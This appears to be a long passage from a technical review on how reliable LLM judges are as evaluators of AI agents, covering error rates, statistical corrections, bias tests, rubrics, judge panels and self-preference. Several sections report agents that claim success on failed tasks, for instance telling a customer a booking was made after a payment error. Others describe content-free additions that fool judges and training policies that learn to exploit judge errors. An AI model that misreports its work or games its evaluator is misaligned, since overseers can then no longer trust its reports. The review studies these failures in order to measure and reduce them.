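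| J | 0.72 | 0.79 |

These judges have indistinguishable accuracy and nearly the same kappa, and Qwen has the higher J. But a developer who doesn't read accepted work before it goes ahead would probably want GPT-5.2, because Qwen accepts more than four times as many failures.

The models also erred for different reasons. Wang and colleagues examined attempts that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, most were successes that the judges rejected, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed earlier evidence. With Qwen, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges accepted, often when the agent had finished only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "nearest".

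When Wang and colleagues used the judges to rank agents, balanced accuracy, (1 + J) / 2, was closely associated with ranking them correctly, but precision, the share of acceptances that are right, was not. In a small training experiment, the more accurate judges produced better agents. Of the two equally accurate judges, GPT-5.2 produced the better agent at its best point in training, but the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end.

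A developer can also trade one error for the other. With GPT-5-mini, requiring votes from at least three of the six methods to accept an attempt gave a false acceptance rate of about 12% and a false rejection rate of 7%. Requiring five votes changed these to about 4% and 33%.

The difficulty of the requests also matters. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on plans for calling software tools, such as looking up a customer and then opening a support ticket. A program compared each plan with a known correct sequence and scored its choice of tools, inputs, order and coverage of the request. The judges scored the same four qualities. On hard requests, with no correct sequence to consult, all six judges reached 77% to 82% agreement with the program's scores, and the largest models did little better than the smallest.

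That figure includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of correct verdicts. The judge can score each quality 0, 0.5 or 1, and the match is 1 minus the difference between its score and the program's. A judge that answered 0.5 every time, without reading anything, would reach at least 50%. The figure also doesn't distinguish scores that were too high from scores that were too low.

Some of the shortfall may come from the reference. Verma and colleagues made requests harder by making them vaguer but kept the same correct sequence, and a vague request can have more than one reasonable answer. Human reviewers agreed with the program on 92.7% of scores in a sample of 120 hard records, so the reference is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

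Judges can do much better on narrow questions. *APEX-Agents* (2026) gave a judge one rubric criterion at a time, along with a record of the changes the agent had made. It reports 98.5% accuracy, and the judge's precision and recall imply a J of about 0.97. The tasks differ too much from Verma and colleagues' for a fair comparison, but the two sets of results show why a developer should measure the judge on her own questions, at the difficulty she expects.

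### Rare failures

If nearly all outputs are good, a judge can be very accurate and still miss most of the bad ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used models to look for faulty items in BLiMP, a test made of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. Human judges found about 5.5% of the pairs faulty, so a checker that never flagged anything would have been right on 94.5% of them. A panel of models reached 95% accuracy but found only 11% of the faulty pairs. A single person was less accurate, at 87%, but found 47% of the faulty pairs.

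False alarms are the opposite problem, and they can make an evaluator unusable. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI products for teachers and pupils. Each of the 21 judges looks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise, and its flags go to analysts. On 2,482 invented test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which the team considered only 24 justified, a precision of 0.6%.

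False alarms made up less than 8% of the judges' 52,122 verdicts, so the judges were not especially inaccurate. But real failures were so rare that false alarms far outnumbered them, as in the search for invented references.

The team chose a model for each judge separately and rewrote rubrics so that only clear and serious faults would count. For most judges, it also ran the same model several times and raised a flag only if every run failed the output. The judges then raised 88 flags, of which 43 were justified. Precision rose to 49%, and false alarms fell from 3,978 to 45.

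Like extra human labels, extra runs correct only random errors. If each run has an independent 10% chance of flagging a sound answer, all three will flag it only 0.1% of the time. But a panel that must be unanimous will also miss a real fault 27% of the time if each run detects it 90% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this for a queue that analysts read later, but say it would be wrong for live moderation.

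The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the team checked the early flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. The team also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the results. The number of justified flags rose from 24 to 43, so either the old judges had missed real failures or the team had dismissed some in the first check.

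To check that the gentler rubrics still caught serious faults, the team wrote 570 cases with an obvious violation, and the final judges caught all of them. Planting faults is practical when real ones are rare. If 2% of outputs are bad, a developer would have to label about 3,000 random outputs to find 60 bad ones. But this method tests a judge only on the kinds of failure someone thought to plant, and catching obvious faults is little evidence that the judge can handle borderline cases.

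Inserted faults are most informative when the developer reports results for each kind separately. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into records of medical agents at work. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of them but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A rule-based checker combined with a majority vote of language-model judges caught 97%.

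### Recovering the true success rate

A developer often wants to know what share of an agent's work is correct, and the share that the judge accepts is a biased answer. If she knows the judge's two error rates, she can undo the bias. Let S be the true success rate, A the share of outputs the judge accepts, FA the false acceptance rate and FR the false rejection rate. The judge accepts most good outputs and some bad ones:

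A = S × (1 − FR) + (1 − S) × FA

Collecting the terms in S gives the relation already used for release decisions:

A = FA + S × (1 − FA − FR) = FA + J × S

and therefore

S = (A − FA) / J.

In the running example, S = (0.55 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 0.30, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

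A judge overstates an agent's success rate when the true rate is below FA / (FA + FR) and understates it when the true rate is above that point. For the judge in the example, the point is 80%, so it overrates weak agents and underrates very strong ones.

Collecting more verdicts only makes the wrong estimate more precise. The usual 95% interval around the accepted share from 1,000 verdicts is 55% ± 3 points, which excludes the true rate of 30%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals almost never contained the true rate, while intervals around the corrected figure contained it about 95% of the time.

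The corrected figure has a wider interval because the developer has to estimate the error rates too. If she has n judge verdicts, m_bad labelled bad outputs and m_good labelled good ones, the squared standard error is approximately

[ A(1 − A)/n + (1 − S)² × FA(1 − FA)/m_bad + S² × FR(1 − FR)/m_good ] / J².

The 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors on each side. Suppose the developer labels 200 of the 1,000 attempts at random, finds 140 bad and 60 good, and has only the judge's verdict on the other 800. The three terms are 0.00031, 0.00084 and 0.00014. Dividing their sum by 0.25 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.072, so her estimate is 30% ± 14 points. Unlimited further verdicts from the judge would only narrow this to ± 12 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false acceptance rate.

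Dividing by J² widens the interval when the judge is weak. With everything else equal, halving J doubles the width. When J is close to 0, a small error in the estimated rates can push the corrected figure below 0% or above 100%.

The formula also shows how to split the labels. The best ratio of bad to good cases is

m_bad / m_good = (1 − S) × √(FA(1 − FA)) / ( S × √(FR(1 − FR)) ).

In the example, the developer would want about 3.8 bad cases for every good one, so 200 labels would divide into roughly 158 bad and 42 good. If the agent were right 80% of the time, she would instead want about five good cases for every two bad ones. She doesn't know these quantities in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten cases of each kind and using the rough results to plan the rest.

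Labelling more of the outputs that the judge rejected, in order to find bad cases, distorts the error rates because the sample then depends on the judge's verdicts. If the developer labelled 50 acceptances and 150 rejections, the false acceptance rate would appear to be about 15% instead of 40%. She must either weight the two groups back to their true proportions or choose cases without looking at the verdicts.

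### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

The developer could get a simpler estimate by ignoring the judge and counting how many of the 200 randomly labeled sample are correct, which would give 30% ± 6.4 points. The correction did much worse, even with all its extra verdicts, because it used the labels only to learn about the judge and discarded what they show about the agent.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats random labels alone. If the two error rates are equal, J must be above about 0.71 even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are correct. None of the seven judges they tested against human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

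Prediction-powered inference uses the labels for both purposes. It takes the judge's acceptance rate on the unlabelled attempts and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the success rate in the labelled sample. Suppose 66 of the 200 labelled attempts (33%) happen to be correct and the judge accepts 113 (56.5%), overstating the rate by 23.5 points. If it accepts 55% of the other 800, the estimated success rate is 55 − 23.5 = 31.5%. The judge accepted a slightly higher share of the labelled sample than of the rest, which indicates that the sample was slightly better, and the method adjusts for this.

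With a judge this weak, the full adjustment adds more noise than it removes. A tuned version uses only part of it:

estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's acceptance rate on unlabelled outputs − its acceptance rate on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the labels. Here it is about 0.34, and the estimate becomes 32.5%. With 200 labels and 800 further verdicts, the four approaches have these margins of error:

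| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ± 14 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ± 7.7 points |
| Labels alone | ± 6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ± 5.8 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering holds generally: in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. They also proved that for pass-or-fail verdicts, no method can improve on the tuned version of prediction-powered inference without further assumptions.

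The proof assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones the developer wants to evaluate. Lee and colleagues defend the older Rogan–Gladen correction for cases where they are not. Suppose the labels come from an old dataset in which half of the outputs were correct. The judge would accept 65% of those outputs, overstating the success rate by 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from the judge's 55% on the new outputs gives 40%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction still gives the correct 30%. It works as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same, but they may differ for a new agent and can also change when the judge does. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day.

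A developer who can label a random sample of the current outputs should use tuned prediction-powered inference. If she has only older labels, but has good reason to think the judge's error rates still hold, she can use the Rogan–Gladen correction instead.

### How many labels to collect

The number of cases needed depends on what the developer wants to learn. Thirty good and 30 bad cases are enough to identify a useless judge, but not to tell a good one from a fair one. If both error rates are around 20%, a sample of that size gives J to within about 20 points. With 100 of each, the margin is about 11 points.

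Showing that false acceptances are rare takes more bad cases. If the judge rejects all of 60 bad outputs, the developer can be 95% confident that its false acceptance rate is below 5%. For the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the judge must reject all of about 300. Several of MagicSchool's judges were tested on far fewer planted cases. One caught all 12 of its cases, which is compatible with a detection rate as low as 73.5%.

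The table gives the approximate numbers of labels needed to estimate an agent's success rate to within 5 percentage points. It assumes that half of the outputs are correct, the two error rates are equal, and the judge has scored a very large number of outputs.

| Judge's J | Rogan–Gladen correction | Tuned prediction-powered inference | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 75 | 385 |
| 0.8 | 220 | 140 | 385 |
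| 0.7 | 400 | 200 | 385 |
| 0.5 | 1,150 | 290 | 385 |

A margin of 10 points needs about a quarter as many labels, but these formulas become unreliable when there are very few. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free software package that applies prediction-powered inference and does not report results from fewer than 15 labels. A safer minimum is 30 labels for each system under test.

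Arawjo also gives a rule for deciding whether a judge is worth using, based on the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. When there are plenty of judge verdicts, this is roughly the share of human labels that the judge can replace. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile at 0.4 or above and too poor to use below 0.2. The judge in the running example has a squared correlation of 0.21, so it could replace at most about a fifth of the human labels.

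*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that a study is more efficient when it collects more human ratings on the kinds of task where the judge predicts them badly. If a judge is nearly always right about whether code runs but often wrong about whether it is secure, reviewers should spend most of their time on security. The developer then makes a separate estimate for each kind of task and weights the estimates by how common each kind is.

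## Testing for errors tied to wording, order and rubric

A judge's overall error rates don't show whether it makes systematic errors, such as accepting bad work more often when it has headings and bullet points. To find such an error, a developer can make a second version of each output that differs in one feature but is just as good, have the judge score both versions, and count how often the verdict changes.

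| Feature | How to build the test | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Submit the same item several times | The share of changed verdicts is the baseline for the other tests |
| Order | Show the same two answers in both orders | Count how often the winner changes, and which position gains |
| Length | Add text with no new content; separately, cut a complete answer short | The judge should ignore the padding but notice the missing part |
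| Format | Keep the words and change headings, bullets or spacing | Compare the judge's preference with that of human readers |
| Paraphrase | Reword the output and keep its facts | Count changes only after a person has checked that the meaning survived |

A count of changed verdicts means little without a baseline. If 12% of verdicts change when the judge sees the same items again, and 15% change when the layout is altered, the layout accounts for only about 3 percentage points. The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose a developer reformats 100 outputs and 20 verdicts change. If 11 move towards acceptance and 9 towards rejection, the judge is unstable but has no clear bias. If 17 move towards acceptance and 3 towards rejection, it probably favours the new format, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000.

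A pass-or-fail judge is best tested on outputs whose correct labels the tester already knows. She can then calculate how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails outputs in each format, and work out what those error rates would become if an agent adopted the format the judge favours.

### Order

Published figures for order effects vary widely. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges choose one summary from each pair. Swapping the order reversed the choice in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Norman and colleagues found a median reversal rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 8% on MT-Bench to 25% on JudgeBench. The forced choice probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, because a judge that sees two summaries as equal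 still has to pick one. If the judge may call a pair equal, the developer should separately count the pairs it calls equal in only one order.

A high reversal rate could also come from a judge that is guessing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows how to distinguish guessing from position bias. If the judge picks answer X with probability p wherever X appears, two runs produce different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If the judge ignores the answers and picks the first position with probability q, swapping the answers changes the winner with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. In that study the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs, so guessing alone can't explain the result. Below 50%, either explanation is possible, and the developer has to check which position gained.

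An AI evaluator can favor the second answer it reads rather than the first. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. Shown each pair in both orders, it picked the second summary both times for 794 of them and the first summary both times for one.

Two different answers of similar quality make a better test of order bias than two identical ones. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges two copies of the same answer and found almost no order bias, at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first. Yet one of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a strong order bias in Norman and colleagues' tests. Soumik's test may have missed it because the judges could declare a tie, which is the obvious verdict on two identical texts.

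*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also compares a judge's choices between answers with the scores it gives each answer separately. If the scores are nearly equal but the judge picks the same winner every time, the developer shouldn't take that consistency as evidence that the winner is much better.

Order can matter even when the judge sees one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged scoring rubrics and found that the top-ranked candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest average bias of the judges tested, but its top choice changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

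### Length

Soumik's results appear to contradict those of Norman and colleagues on whether judges favour long answers. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was less than 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik built 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but contained no new facts. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter.

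| Judge | Length score on Soumik's pairs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Norman and colleagues tested all five of these models too, so the choice of judges can't explain the disagreement. It probably comes from differences between the pairs. Answers in MT-Bench differ in quality, so a judge that uses length only to settle close calls will rarely show it there, whereas Soumik made every pair a close call. The near-zero correlations are still surprising, because longer answers often contain more useful material and even an unbiased judge should show some positive correlation. The way the paper calculated the figure may have hidden it. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their one rubric and one measure.

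The kind of extra text also matters. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that judges penalised obvious filler, but many rewarded an added clause that sounded authoritative and had no content. A developer should therefore test with the kind of padding her agent produces, such as a long closing summary of everything it did.

A judge that ignores length might also ignore missing content, so it also needs to be tested on answers that have been cut short. Soumik cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

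### Format and wording

Format had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly favoured text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullets, over the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. The preference might have been reasonable, since formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik gave 30 of the pairs to two people. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The gap is wide, though two readers are a very small sample.

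Gupta and Joshi report that certain additions with no content can make some judges accept even plainly wrong answers, and that larger judges are not reliably better at resisting them. A test set should include outputs that contain no real work, and the judge should reject all of them. The error rate on this test may still understate the risk in training, where a policy can learn to trigger the error.

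The wording of the judge's own instructions needs the same test. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) identifies sensitivity to the prompt as one reason a judge applies the same rubric differently from one run to the next. The paper's remedy is to fix the rubric's text in advance and require evidence for each score.

### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

RAND, an American research organisation, has published free software that builds many of these tests automatically (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026, *Judge Reliability Harness*). One model rewrites each output, another checks that the new version has the intended label, and a person can accept, edit or reject it. The judge then scores the results.

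The researchers tested four judges on four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains school essays marked from 1 to 6, HarmBench tests for harmful content, FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens public safety, and AgentHarm contains records of agents responding to harmful requests. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the expected label on the first three benchmarks, averaged over the judges.

| Change to the output | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
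|---|---|---|---|
| None, same item again | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Spacing or indentation | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | not tested | 63% | 50% |

No judge was reliable in every test. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest judge, had the best average on HarmBench and FORTRESS, while Gemini 2.5 Pro narrowly beat it on PERSUADE.

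Dev and colleagues conclude that layout disturbs judges more than rewording does. That fits the results on PERSUADE and HarmBench, but FORTRESS shows the opposite. The first row also shows that the judges matched the expected mark on only 38% of unaltered essays, so their low accuracy after a change of spacing is mostly not due to the spacing. A developer using the software should compare the judge's verdict on each altered text with its verdict on the original, as well as with the label.

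The samples are also tiny, at about ten items per benchmark. A judge that gets 6 out of 10 right could have a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. The results are a good reason to run such tests, but they can't reliably rank the four judges.

For AgentHarm, the software edited 16 agent records to break the rubric and 16 to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this benchmark, accepted 5 of the bad records and rejected 1 of the good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 2 bad records and rejected 4 good ones, so the two models were equally accurate. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 bad records by hand, so automatic edits to long agent records need human review before use.

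### Errors that come from the rubric

A judge can read an output correctly and still give a poor verdict because the rule it applies is unclear. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* tested this with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published principles for its models. For 20 of the rules, judges disagreed about more than half of the scenarios, and replacing the judge won't settle what those rules mean.

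A judge can also apply a rule differently when it checks other rules at the same time. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and a simplified set of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Each judge checked every rule in a separate call, then checked the whole set in one call. A reply that breaks any one rule fails the whole set, so the two procedures should give the same verdict.

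In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57 rules.

The procedures disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, depending on the judge, and on 40% to 80% with 57. Between 65% and 79% of individual rules showed a statistically significant shift, almost always towards leniency in the full set. The judges could add up their findings. When they had to list a verdict on every rule first, their overall verdict nearly always matched the list, but the list was more lenient than the separate checks.

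Some of the growth comes simply from running more checks. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of separate checks, and its errors are independent. Two checks will produce at least one false alarm on about 4% of sound replies, and 57 checks will do so on about 68%. The verdict on the full set may therefore have been right in many of the disagreements.

The shifts in individual rules are better evidence of leniency because they compare two verdicts on the same rule. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as being warm or concise, but judges also became more lenient about staying within an agreed scope and preventing imminent harm. Liao and colleagues had no reference labels, so their results can't show which verdict was right. A developer can run both procedures on her own labelled set to see which gives the right verdict more often.

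Telling the judge to work through every rule reduced inconsistency for three judges but increased it for two. Training a Gemma model to match its own separate verdicts cut inconsistency on new conversations from 71% to 38%, though this helps only if those verdicts were right. Automatically rewriting the rules, which added explicit priorities and exemptions, made about 20% of conversations consistent and 4% inconsistent.

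### Repairing the rubric

Judges of agents often pass a failed attempt because the agent describes it as a success. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to reduce this by learning the rubric's text from labelled attempts:

1. A judge scores a batch of attempts with a general rubric.
2. A model reads the attempts that the judge got wrong, together with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe the evidence the judge missed.
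3. The program keeps the new rubric if it does at least as well as the best so far on a separate validation set.
4. After many rounds, it fixes the best version and tests it on new tasks.

On 62 customer-service attempts, 52 of which had failed, the learned rubric cut false acceptances from 9 to 6. In one of the three cases it caught, the booking system had returned a payment error, but the agent had told the customer that the booking was made.

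This is a third fewer false acceptances, though the paper describes it as roughly half as many, and a difference of three cases could be chance. The judge also rejected 8 of the 10 successful attempts under each rubric. J therefore rose only from 0.03 to 0.08, so the judge could barely tell success from failure under either rubric. The judge was a small model, and the method may do more for a stronger one. Simply adding four labelled examples to the prompt raised false acceptances to 17.

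Better evidence comes from Microsoft, where Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge for agents that operate websites. They made several changes to the way the judge works:

- It writes the rubric from the task alone, before seeing the attempt. When a model wrote and applied the rubric in one step, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done.
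- It leaves out requirements that the user never stated, and it doesn't deduct points under several criteria for one early mistake.
- It applies conditional criteria only when the condition arises. If the user will accept ordinary blueberries when organic ones are sold out, the judge doesn't require both.
- It selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and the screenshots override the agent's claims.
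- It scores how well the agent acted separately from whether the user got the result. An agent stopped by a login page can do well on the first and fail the second.
- It looks separately for unrequested side effects, such as buying a warranty along with the product.

The researchers compared this judge with two older methods, WebVoyager and WebJudge, and ran all three on GPT-5.2. They had used the first set of attempts while developing the judge, so the second set, which outside annotators labelled, is the fairer test.

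| Judge | First set: bad accepted | First set: good rejected | Second set: bad accepted | Second set: good rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| New judge | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The new judge made fewer errors of both kinds on the first set. On the second set, it accepted far fewer bad attempts than either older method but rejected more good ones. Its J on that set was 0.61, compared with 0.54 for WebVoyager. This is a modest gain overall, but a large one for anyone mainly concerned with false acceptances.

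Some of the apparent false rejections may have been correct. When the outside annotators saw the judge's reasoning, they changed 17% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed faults they had missed at first, or deferred to the judge.

### Swapping order and repeating runs

The usual remedy for order bias is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie when the results conflict. In Soumik's tests, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, it cut GPT-4o's agreement from 73% to 62% because every tie counts as an error. Treating a conflict as "undecided" and getting another opinion avoids that loss. Swapping can also make other biases look smaller, including a judge's preference for models related to itself, because the conflicting verdicts cancel out and dilute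 the average.

If a judge always picks the first answer, averaging repeated runs won't help unless the developer shuffles the order of the answers or of the rubric's criteria between runs, which cancels some of the order bias.

The most direct way to reduce format bias is to strip headings and bullets before judging, unless presentation is part of the task. Asking the judge to reason step by step helped less, reducing Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for formatted text from 0.76 to 0.60. Statistical corrections also need testing. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, a correction for length lowered one nearly unbiased judge's recall of the best items from 0.93 to 0.87.

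### Panels of judges

A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of bad outputs. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote accepts about 10%. If all three accept the same bad outputs, the vote still accepts 20%, and the panel costs three times as much as a single judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority label of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

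k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the weighting used the correct answers.

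This result has two caveats. First, Kohli identified the best judge using the same labels as the comparison, and a developer without labels wouldn't know which judge to pick. The panel beat its average member, which was right about 68% of the time, so it offers some protection against picking a bad judge. Second, many of the items were ambiguous, and some of the shared "errors" may have been defensible readings. But the judges also had only about two effective votes on a test of chatbot answers. In Dev and colleagues' small test on agent records, the best panel of three only tied the best single judge.

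*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats how correlated the judges' errors are, and how much a panel helps, as quantities to measure for each set of judges. A developer with a reference set can measure both before paying for a panel. If the errors are highly correlated, adding a second kind of evidence will probably help more than adding a second model.

### Splitting the rubric and adding tools

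Asking about one criterion at a time limits the influence of surrounding rules and shows which criterion caused a rejection. It also multiplies the cost and creates more chances for false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to check each strict requirement in its own call and group the style criteria together. The developer should then measure the false rejection rate of the combined verdict, since 20 separate checks that each wrongly fail 1% of good outputs could together reject 18% of them.

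Tools can give a judge evidence that rewording the rubric cannot. For example, a short program counts words more reliably than a judge does. *Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (2025) describes a judge that combined written analysis with checks run as code and outperformed other judges trained for evaluation. That system also included new training and a final step that refined the analyses, so the tools may explain only part of the gain.

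## When the evaluator grades its own work

A judge's verdict can also depend on who wrote the work. Many developers have one model do a task and then judge the result, because this costs little and the conversation already contains most of what the judge needs. Suppose a model compares its own software patch with another model's and picks its own. Its patch may be better, or the model may show self-preference, meaning it gives its own patch more credit than it would give an equally good patch by another model.

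A separate problem is that the model may rate a single patch higher in the conversation where it wrote it than it would if a user pasted the same patch into a new conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) named this effect in *Self-Attribution Bias*. The text is identical in both cases, so neither its quality nor its style can explain the difference.

### Measuring self-preference against a control

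Early studies of self-preference counted how often a judge chose its own output. A model that writes the better answer 80% of the time ought to choose itself 80% of the time, so the count alone shows nothing. Later studies used questions where some outside standard, such as an answer key, establishes which answer is better. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, g the rate at which it votes for itself in those comparisons, and w the rate at which it votes for itself when its answer is worse. Then

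excess votes for itself = (1 − a) × w − a × (1 − g).

If a judge's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge picks it in 90% of those cases and 50% of the others, it picks its own answer 74% of the time overall. This is 14 points too high because the judge wrongly picks its own answer in 20% of all comparisons and wrongly rejects it in 6%.

Several studies therefore used w to measure bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in this measure in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. The questions a judge answered wrongly are mostly ones it finds hard, and a judge that can't solve a problem may not recognise the solution either. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time, and the resulting w of 50% will look like severe self-preference.

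Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Both face the same correct answer from a third model, the reference:

Δ = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer over the reference) − P(judge votes for the other model's wrong answer over the reference).

A judge's self-preference is its average Δ over many questions. A judge that guesses has a Δ of 0. On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B voted for its own wrong answers 48.1% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 49.6%, so it showed no self-preference. The rates for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B were 54.1% and 34.1%, a 20-point gap, though it had got only about 20 problems wrong.

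Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies. Wei-Lin Chen's team used tasks with checkable answers. Zhi-Yuan Chen's team used open-ended tasks and had three outside models vote for the better answer. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied news summaries. Mahbub and Feng used reading questions to test whether rewording an answer hides its author. The table gives the range across judges.

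| Tasks | Votes for own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, code, multiple choice | 15% to 68% | −13 to +23 points |
| Instructions, translation, truthfulness | 22% to 50% | −2 to +23 points |
| News summaries | 47% to 50% | −23 to −18 points |
| Reading questions | 30% to 35% | −8 to +7 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. (The paper's abstract could be read as saying the reverse, but the results and conclusion are clear.) The judges were also about as unsure when voting on their own wrong answers as on other models', which fits the explanation that they were struggling with the questions.

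The 10.4% is an average, and judges that marked their own answers down lower it, so it is a poor guide to any one judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the excess for Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 3 points for the smallest to 19 for the largest.

Two wrong answers may not be equally wrong, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only other models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and again using only models of similar overall ability. Both gave consistent but noisier results. This is a bigger concern for open-ended tasks, where two answers can both lose to a third without being equally good.

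The result also doesn't justify letting models grade themselves, because a judge that votes for its own wrong answer 48% of the time passes a lot of bad work, whatever the cause. The control helps the developer choose a remedy. If the judge is just as likely to vote for another model's wrong answer, hiding which model wrote an answer won't help, and the developer needs either outside evidence or a judge that can solve the problem itself.

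### More capable judges are not more neutral

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference on answers of equal quality. Their method has four steps:

1. Two outside models score the answers of 20 models to 100 prompts, from 0 to 10.
2. Two answers to the same prompt count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25.
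3. Each of the 20 models judges its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. The researchers count how often it picks its own answer both times.
4. The model then judges equal pairs written by others. The researchers name one answer in each pair as the target, count how often the model picks it both times, and subtract this rate from the rate in step 3.

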